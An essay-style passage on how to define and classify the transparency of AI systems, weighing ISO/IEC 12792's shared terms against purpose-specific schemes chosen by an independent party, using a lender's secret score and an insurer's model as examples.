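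The paper introduces transparency as a matter of degree, but its formal definition requires an answer to every question. A role that could answer 19 out of 20 questions would count the same as one that could answer none. Counting the answers would restore the degrees, but it would also treat "Was I hired?" and "Was I treated fairly?" as equally important.

The researchers defend leaving out understanding by arguing that answerability comes first, because no presentation can convey information that the process never kept. That is a good reason to check answerability before redesigning a screen, but it does not make an answer useful to someone who can't follow it. They name this as the main problem still to solve.

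### One common classification or a choice by purpose

The standard argument for a common scheme, given by ISO/IEC, is that people with different backgrounds understand each other better if they use the same terms, and that later standards for particular industries can build on those terms. A hospital and a vendor that use the same list of items can at least agree on what the contract covers.

Another reason is that if every organisation picks its own scheme, each will pick one that makes its own system look good. The lender would report that its secret score is fully simulatable, the institute would report Class I, and the agent's company would advertise plans, reasons and forecasts. All three could truthfully claim the best result on some scheme, and a buyer would learn little from comparing them.

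Hayes and colleagues instead hold that transparency is always of something, for some audience and for a particular purpose. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the points behind the secret score, and would gain nothing from seven billion published weights. A researcher studying how language models learn is in the opposite position. A fixed ranking of the two systems would therefore mislead either the applicant or the researcher.

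A shared scheme also affects which problems get attention. Aula and Erkkilä argue that the technical reading of transparency draws attention to some policy problems and away from others, including democratic and economic ones. If regulators measured transparency only by the nested levels, they could discuss the size of the insurer's tree precisely, but they would have no way to ask why the insurer investigates some customers more than others.

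The first argument is for common terms and the second is against a common ranking, so they conflict less than they seem to. ISO/IEC 12792 itself supplies terms without ranking anything. People can agree on what "simulatable" means and still decide case by case whether it matters.

Even when a classification is chosen to fit a purpose, a company could still easily pick one that serves its own purpose and makes it look good. Someone other than the organisation under assessment should therefore choose the classification, before the results are known. A regulator could, for instance, require every lender to show that refused applicants can find out what would have changed the decision. The secret score would fail that test despite its six easy additions.
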